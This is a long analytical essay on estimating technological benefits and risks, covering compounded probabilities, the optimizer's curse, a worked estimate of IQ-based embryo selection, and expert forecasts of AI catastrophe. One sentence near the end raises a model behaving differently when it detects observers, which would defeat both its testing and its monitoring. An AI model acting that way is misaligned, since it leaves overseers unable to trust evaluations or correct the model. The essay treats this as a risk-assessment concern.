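A scenario may be right about what a technology can do and still be wrong about what will happen. Yudkowsky made this point about AI in another chapter of the same 2008 book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them, because the AI would also need a motive to build them. He finds the same gap in the argument for building AI because it could save millions of lives, and in the argument against building it because it could wipe out humanity. Both arguments also need to show that the AI would choose to do so.

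With less powerful technologies, the missing premise is usually about what people will do. Somebody has to pay for a treatment, deliver it and persuade patients to accept it. Measles still kills children, although a vaccine has existed since 1963. An analyst can expose the gap by changing "could" to "will" in each promise and adding who will act and by when. "AI could end Alzheimer's disease" might become "by 2045, health services will give most patients an AI-designed treatment that halves deaths from Alzheimer's disease", which is specific enough to be assigned a probability.

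### Splitting a promise into steps

The next job is to list everything that has to happen for the promise to come true. For the Alzheimer's treatment, the list might be:

1. AI systems work out what drives the disease.
2. Researchers use that knowledge to design a drug.
3. Trials show that the drug is safe and halves the death rate.
4. Regulators approve it, and manufacturers can make enough.
5. Most patients get it in time.

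If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, and it is generous. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. The result also depends heavily on the figure chosen, since 90% per step gives a total of 59% and 70% gives 17%.

But this is the probability that one particular route works, and patients would benefit if any route did. Suppose AI might also lead to a vaccine (20%) or to a way of detecting the disease early enough for existing drugs to work (10%). If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.67 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. If they share an obstacle, such as the difficulty of getting any drug into the brain, they will tend to fail together and the chance that at least one succeeds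 will be lower.

The analyst then has to exclude the benefit that would have come without AI. If ordinary research has a 30% chance of producing an equally good treatment by 2045, AI makes a difference only in the other 70% of cases. Its contribution is 0.52 × 0.7 = 0.36. If the treatment is worth 100 units, AI should be credited with 36 of them.

Multiplication can also make an outcome look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives five stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Similarly, an AI that had explained Alzheimer's disease would probably be good at designing drugs. A sceptic can make almost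 any promised benefit look very unlikely by adding stages without raising the later probabilities, or by leaving out alternative routes.

### A careful optimist

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is among the most careful of the optimistic scenarios. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in people being hopeful about AI. But he says he is describing what could happen if everything goes right, and he explains what might slow progress.

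In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The results would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He argues mainly that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that more talent could make them much more often.

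Amodei does not think intelligence is enough to do this by itself. He lists five things that limit it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- The need for data. Thinking harder does not replace missing measurements.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Constraints from humans. People make laws, require clinical trials and resist changing their habits.
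- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. Meanwhile, they can hold back the gains from faster research. If a new drug needs six years of research and four years of trials, and AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 4.6, so the drug arrives about twice as fast rather than ten times. Amodei answers that trials can move quickly when a treatment works very well, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. Companies can also test many drugs at once, so a four-year delay need not reduce the number that eventually arrive. These replies are reasonable, but the tenfold figure remains his judgement, since he does not derive it from the five limits.

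### The record to late 2026

Two years later, AI has advanced a great deal in mathematics. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof is a library of about 17 million lines of computer code, and that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed it the next day. No readable version exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

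The economic benefits are much harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it. Those figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not the value of what AI produces. Furman's model leaves out productivity, though he describes the signs of a productivity gain, in passing, as "debatable and not large".

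US Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before the current generation of AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But the researchers think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually, partly because it already seems to be speeding up research.

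Furman is optimistic too, within limits. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his guess that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman expects annual growth in output per worker-hour to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, 1.5% growth raises productivity by 16%, 2.5% by 28% and 10% by 159%. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, while some are losing time as they learn.

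Amodei's list helps explain the contrast. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or regulator, and a computer can check it. Intelligence therefore faces the fewest obstacles in mathematics, and success there is weak evidence of how soon patients will benefit. In the Alzheimer's example, better reasoning would mainly help with the first two steps. If it raised both from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing all five would rise from 33% to 46%. Even if the first two were certain to succeed, the chance would be only 51%, because trials, approval and delivery could each still fail.

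None of this refutes the essay, because Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, and he thought 2026 was the earliest likely date for that. Given the limits he describes, we would expect small productivity gains at this stage, but a sceptic would also have predicted them. The number of new treatments that pass clinical trials over the next several years will be a better test.

### Why optimistic errors do not cancel

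Errors in individual benefit estimates may average out across a whole list of projects, but people carry out only the projects that look best. A project can look best because it is good or because someone overestimated its benefits.

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to lead to disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2006) called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a funder compares ten projects that are all worthless. The estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units, so about two-thirds of them fall between −10 and +10. The average estimate will be close to zero, but the highest will be about 15 on average. The funder picks that project, expects 15 units and gets nothing, even though nobody exaggerated. With a hundred worthless projects, the highest estimate would be about 25 on average.

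The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the fraction of the apparent advantage to keep is

s² ÷ (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the projects' true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5. A speculative project with an error of 10 looks worth 15 units. The fraction is 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 3. A well-studied project with an error of 2 looks worth only 5 units, but the fraction is 25 ÷ 29 = 0.86 and the corrected estimate is 4.3. The well-studied project is the better choice.

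For embryo selection, genetic data give some idea of how large the errors are. For superintelligence, nobody knows either s or e, so we can't calculate a number from the formula, but it still shows which way to adjust. The most exciting benefits usually have the least evidence behind them, so they need the largest discount. Overestimating the benefits may also lead people to underestimate the risks, since people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to judge it less risky.

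A related problem arises when several people can act independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. Although all of them may have meant well, the one most optimistic about publishing made the decision for the whole group.

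Suppose a technology would do more harm than good, and ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they should go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them goes ahead is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If at least six of the ten had to agree before anyone could proceed, the chance of anyone going ahead would be about 3 in a million.

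Real developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes are not independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistake would be 5% with or without a vote. Vetoes can also block good technologies. If each of ten regulators can block a technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, a good technology has a 40% chance of never reaching the public. But no regulator has a worldwide veto over AI, and a developer in one country can go ahead while those in others hold back. A developer that is keen to start but sees equally well-informed rivals declining should suspect that its own estimate is too high.

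## A worked benefit estimate: selecting embryos for intelligence

Embryo selection is one of the few ways to raise intelligence whose benefit can be estimated from data. Companies also advertise expected gains, which can be compared with those estimates. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said they could optimise an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to the Spanish Catholic news site InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so 14 extra points would lift an average child above about 82% of the population. A typical couple should expect much less, perhaps 3 points.

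### How companies rank embryos

The companies use polygenic scores, which are predictions based on many genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers use DNA and test results from a large group of people to estimate how much the average result changes with each extra copy of a variant. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of each. To score an embryo, the company multiplies its number of copies of each variant by the estimated effect and adds up the results. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores +0.4, and one with 1, 0 and 2 copies scores +0.5. Nucleus uses more than seven million variants and says it trained its system on data from more than a million people.

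A couple can send in DNA data for up to twenty embryos and have them ranked by polygenic scores. In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with these scores, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

### What the 14.3 points measure

The precise figure behind the advertisement is 14.3 points. Radar Digital checked it against Nucleus's technical document and found that it is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. A couple without the scores would choose more or less at random and, on average, get an average embryo. The benefit of the scores is therefore the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the average one, which is half as large, or about 7.2 points by Nucleus's own method.

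A short formula gives nearly the same result:

gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula has three parts:

- Across the whole population, the predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √R².
- One couple's embryos differ less than strangers do. The genetic variance among siblings is half the variance in the population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, so R² is divided by 2.
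- The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

If the score explains 5% of the variance, the gain is 3.7 points, and at 15% it is 6.3. A gap of 14.3 points means a gain of 7.15, which requires an R² of about 19%, the same figure Radar Digital reports from the company's tests. For five embryos, 1.16 replaces 1.54 and the gap is 10.8 points, also matching the company's figure. Nucleus therefore calculated the gap correctly, but it is misleading to present the gap as though it were the gain.

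Progress is slow because the gain is proportional to the square root of R², so doubling the gain takes four times the R². *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, found that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points, which corresponds to an R² of about 3.4%. If the 19% figure is right, R² has grown more than fivefold since then, but the gain has only a little more than doubled. The same analysis put the ceiling on the gain from this kind of score at about 9 points.

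### Can the 19% be trusted?

Critics have long suspected that scores for intelligence partly measure family background. In a UC Davis magazine article, Merchant explains that too few people had both given DNA and taken an intelligence test, so researchers used educational attainment instead. Merchant argues that the resulting scores picked up links between people's DNA and their childhood circumstances. A variant that is common in prosperous families will predict success at school even if it does nothing to the brain, but it is useless for choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Orchid, a company that also screens embryos, acknowledges that scores for cognitive ability are weaker when comparing members of the same family.

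The remedy is to test the score on siblings. Nucleus did this with about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and the 19% comes from that test. Deducting something from the 19% for family background would count the same problem twice.

A rival company, Herasight, has published similar results. Its score explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, and the effect was only slightly smaller between siblings, according to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*. Corrected for the unreliability of the tests, the score's correlation with underlying ability was 0.45 (an R² of 20%). The similarity of the two firms' figures is somewhat reassuring, though both sell the service and relied on the same database.

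*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) cites a lower estimate from an outside analysis, which put the advantage over an average embryo at about 5 points. With ten embryos, that would mean an R² of about 9%. The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that Nucleus's 10.8-point figure assumes people do not choose partners who resemble them, which he says is false for cognitive traits. When similar people have children together, more of the genetic variation lies between families and less among one couple's embryos. If the parents' genetic scores correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure), differences between siblings would account for 40% of the variance rather than 50%, and a gain of 7.1 points would fall to 6.4.

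### From ten embryos to one baby

The formula also assumes that the couple has ten embryos to choose from and that the best one becomes a baby. Ten is near the top of what couples can hope for. With five, the expected gain at an R² of 19% is 5.4 points, and with two it is 2.6. A couple with only one usable embryo gains nothing. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, so going from ten to twenty adds only about 1.5 points.

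Many transfers fail, and the couple then has to use the embryo with the next-highest score. Suppose each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby, whatever the embryo's score. With five embryos, there is a 50% chance that the baby comes from the best one, a 25% chance that it comes from the second best, and so on. For couples who do have a baby, the average gain falls from 5.4 points to 3.0.

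The expected gain also depends on ancestry, because most people in the genetic databases are of European descent. Aporia reports that Herasight's score kept 64% of its strength in a sample of Black Americans. If Nucleus's score weakened as much, a Black couple with five embryos could expect a gain of 1.9 points.

| Situation | IQ points |
|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst of ten embryos | 14.3 |
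| Gain from the best of ten over an average embryo | 7.1 |
| Gain from the best of five | 5.4 |
| The same, if half of all transfers fail | 3.0 |
| The same, if the score keeps 64% of its strength | 1.9 |

Parents usually care about more than intelligence. If they gave equal weight to IQ and to a second, unrelated score, such as one for heart disease, they would get about 71% of the possible gain in each, so an IQ gain of 3.0 points would become 2.1. Many genes also affect several traits, so selecting for one trait changes others. These side effects can be helpful. The Herasight study, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* by Wolfram and colleagues, found that people with higher scores for intelligence also tended to have better mental health. But benefit estimates leave out any side effects that nobody has looked for.

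All these figures are averages, and a single child may be far from the average. If a score explains 19% of the IQ differences between siblings, and a couple has two embryos, the one with the higher score would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an embryo picked at random.

### Costs and risks

Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF. A couple who need IVF anyway and can expect 3 points would pay about $2,000 a point. A couple who could conceive without help would also have to pay for the IVF. If it cost $20,000 (an illustrative figure), they would pay about $8,700 a point. The woman would also go through hormone injections and an operation to collect her eggs for no medical reason.

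False confidence is a less visible harm. Parents who believe they have bought 14 points may put pressure on a child who is doing well, or blame the child for not trying. The company's language encourages this belief. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to its phrase "genetic optimization", which suggests that somebody has improved the embryo. Selection changes which child is born rather than making any particular child cleverer, so on a person-affecting view the benefit goes to the parents and the people around the child, not to the child.

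Anyone who thinks embryos have a right to life will also see harm in what happens to the embryos the parents reject. InfoVaticana points out that most of them will stay frozen indefinitely or be destroyed, and that the Catholic Church condemned testing for this purpose in 2008. IVF often leaves unused embryos even without any scores, so selection mainly affects which embryos go unused, but for someone with this belief, no gain in IQ would make up for the harm.

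Inequality harms people outside the family. The price justifies D'Agostino's concern that only some families can afford genetic advantages, though an expected gain of 3 points is small compared with the advantages those families can already buy through schools and tutors. The benefits also depend on ancestry, so some groups would gain less even if access were free.

### The companies and their critics

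Sadeghi denies that the service is eugenics and describes it as giving people information. Herasight also defends embryo screening but is more critical of the industry. Its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, which covers its scores for 17 diseases, argues that customers cannot tell whether their results mean anything unless firms validate their scores properly and disclose their methods. This advice is sound, but it also favours Herasight, which has published its validation.

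The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that polygenic embryo selection is advancing too fast and on too little evidence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer it, because nobody has shown that it is effective and safe. The society also considers choosing for intelligence or height to be outside the scope of reproductive medicine. More evidence could resolve the concerns about effectiveness and safety, but the objection about scope would remain even if the scores were perfect.

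The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, considered only whether the advertisements were true. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the division found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The finding does not rule out a real average gain, since a score that ranks two embryos correctly 64% of the time is useful but hardly accurate. The division can only recommend changes, and an opinion article in Live Science (2026) calls the lack of regulation troubling.

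### What people say and what they choose

An analyst also needs to know how many people would use the scores. Earlier surveys suggested that most would use them for health and far fewer for other traits. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports an American survey of 1,435 people in which 72–77% approved of selecting embryos for health conditions and only 30–36% approved of selecting for traits. The answers also depend on presentation. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that people approved less if they read a list of concerns at the start of the survey rather than at the end. Most of the difference came from people becoming unsure, and outright disapproval rose only slightly.

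Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, separated wanting the information from using it. They divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. They asked 735 of them whether they would test embryos for each of four conditions or traits. They showed the other 732 pairs of embryos with genetic information and had them choose one from each pair. University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, the press release, gives the results:

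| Condition or trait | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Average willingness to test was 67% for the medical conditions, heart disease and vision impairment, and 61% for the non-medical traits, low IQ and antisocial behaviour. But when people had to choose between embryos, they avoided those at raised risk of low IQ or antisocial behaviour almost as often as those at raised risk of heart disease, and much more often than those at raised risk of vision impairment. A further 623 people in China showed the same pattern. Awad attributes this to people being uneasy about asking for such information but acting on it once they have it.

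The choices were hypothetical, and people who have to pick one of two embryos will use whatever information they are given. The researchers note that they described every prediction in the same clear format, which made the predictions for behaviour look more reliable than they are. They also asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ, which may explain why more people were willing. Even so, a regulator should not assume that parents who come for a disease test will ignore an IQ prediction on the same page. Demand for selection on intelligence could be much higher than surveys that ask about it in principle suggest.

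### Why this estimate is possible

Nobody has yet followed children selected for intelligence into adulthood, but siblings are a good substitute because, like embryos from the same couple, they are random draws from the same parents' genes. Researchers can therefore test a genetic score on thousands of adult siblings now instead of waiting twenty years. The siblings in UK Biobank grew up decades ago, so the results may not carry over perfectly to children born today.

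The possible errors are also modest. If the true R² is half of what Nucleus reports, the gain falls by about 30%. If the estimate of 3 points is off by up to a factor of two, the true gain is between 1.5 and 6 points, at a price of $1,000 to $4,000 a point. Parents can make a sensible decision within that range. Selection also introduces no new genetic variants for their descendants to inherit.

The effects on other people are small for now. About 2% of American babies are conceived through IVF, according to Komando. If all those families used the scores and gained 3 points, the average IQ of all the babies born that year would rise by 0.06 points. Widespread use would be harder to assess. Part of the value of a higher IQ comes from outperforming other people, for instance when competing for university places, and that part disappears if everyone gains equally. If most parents relied on the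 same two or three companies, a harmful side effect they had missed would affect a large part of a generation. Sibling data would help little in judging the far larger genetic enhancements that some people propose as a response to the risks of AI, because those would produce children unlike any sibling in the database.

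## Estimating risks that are hard to bound

An error of a factor of two hardly matters to a couple choosing an embryo, but estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and cannot be checked against anything like the sibling data. Analysts have to rely on expert judgement, arguments that a disaster is unlikely, and an assumption about how bad the worst disaster could be. All of these can be wrong, and analysts' hopes for a technology can distort them further.

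### A tournament about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast the chance of global disasters. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. They debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages.

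Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the other participants would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

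| AI-caused event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is 8 times the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 and 200 times their estimate for 2030. Individual forecasters differed far more than the two groups did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) converts the forecasts for 2100 into annual risks. Seven of the 163 people who answered put the risk from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

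Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

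Reciprocal scores are weak grounds for deciding which group's risk estimates to trust, because they reward knowledge of other people's opinions. Participants with high scores gave lower risks. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common.

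The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better on these benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. The forecasters who did well on those questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

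### What AI researchers answer

The largest survey of people who build AI took a different approach, with many more respondents and much less thought from each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those they contacted took part. The researchers divided the respondents at random and put one of three questions about extinction to each group:

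- What is the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species? The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- What is the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause it? The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- What is the probability that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

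The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median for the second question was also higher than for the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. This is the conjunction fallacy again, among people who use probability in their work.

Wording affects the general public's estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the tournament's 2023 report in which college graduates estimated existential risk. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events, expressed as odds, gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may depend less on wording, but nobody has shown how much less. They may also not know the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)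 found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

### Forecasts from 2026

Newer forecasts are more useful to someone choosing how fast to proceed, because they give separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the same kind of catastrophe as in 2022. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

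The gap of eight percentage points is only a rough measure of how much risk faster progress might add, because a world with rapid progress could differ from a slow one in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries. The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, so the baseline has dangers of its own.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first of the researchers' three questions to 241 models from 33 developers. Their agreement adds very little evidence, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, including these surveys.

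### What an average can give

Averaging works when people make different mistakes. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual on the questions that have resolved. Mistakes that people share do not cancel, however. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.3. The number of independent forecasters who would be equally informative is

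n ÷ (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of people. For 100 people the answer is 3.3, and for 1,000 people it is still 3.3.

AI forecasts show plenty of shared error. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported. Faster progress than expected undermines any forecast of low risk that relied on AI developing slowly, though it does not prove that the danger is greater than expected.

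The choice of average also matters, because someone could quote any of several different figures as "the experts' view". Grilo calculated three averages of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, leaving out the zeros. Compounded over the 78 years to 2100, the mean annual risk comes to about 9%, the median to 1% and the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) to 0.4%.

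The right way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A decision-maker who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary mean, which is about 10%. One who thinks both groups are interpreting the same evidence with random errors that multiply might prefer the geometric mean, which is 1.5%. The sceptics' estimate barely affects the ordinary mean, which would fall by only 0.06 percentage points if that estimate were zero. The geometric mean would fall to zero if even one estimate were zero.

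It is safer to keep the range and check whether the decision changes within it. If the same option is best at both 0.4% and 9%, there is no need to argue over averages. If it isn't, the most useful next step is to look for evidence that would bring the two sides closer. The 22 participants tried this by looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

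### When the reassuring argument is wrong

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030, 0.0001%, is one in a million. Safety reports on dangerous technologies sometimes give figures as low as that or lower. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that such a figure is really the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is the sum of two parts:

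P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer's report puts the risk at one in a million. A regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. Then:

- if the argument is sound: 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.99 in a million
- if the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 in a million

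The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the stated risk, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. If the developer refined its calculation and lowered the stated risk to one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million, so the regulator would learn more from having someone check the argument.

It is reasonable to assume a 1% chance that a risk estimate contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. The mistake can lie in the background theory, in the model of the particular case or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the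 Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

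Physicists have had to estimate such a risk for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year for one American machine. The argument needed about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be here to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom spotted this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a bolder remark by Michelangelo Mangano that the chance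 of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that a physicist has overlooked something is far larger than that.

The weak point of the correction is that nobody can measure the risk if the argument is flawed. If the regulator had put that risk at one in ten, the total would have been about 1,000 in a million. At one in a million, there would have been no correction. The formula is still useful for working backwards from an acceptable total risk. If the regulator will accept 2 in a million, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw, the developer has to show that the risk would be no higher than about 1 in 10,000 even if its main argument failed.

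One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal. People have described plausible ways for superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. But waiting has dangers too, so the argument that delay is safe deserves the same scrutiny. Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed also lowers very high estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. If there is a 20% chance that the argument for this estimate is flawed, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%.

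Developers can reduce the problem by adding a second, independent argument. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the regulator's example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. An AI company might cite its tests of a model's behaviour and its monitoring of the model in use. But if both assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects observers, they are not independent, and one mistake would defeat both. Ord and colleagues also recommend having outsiders repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue for danger while a "blue team" attempts an objective assessment.

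### Where to stop counting

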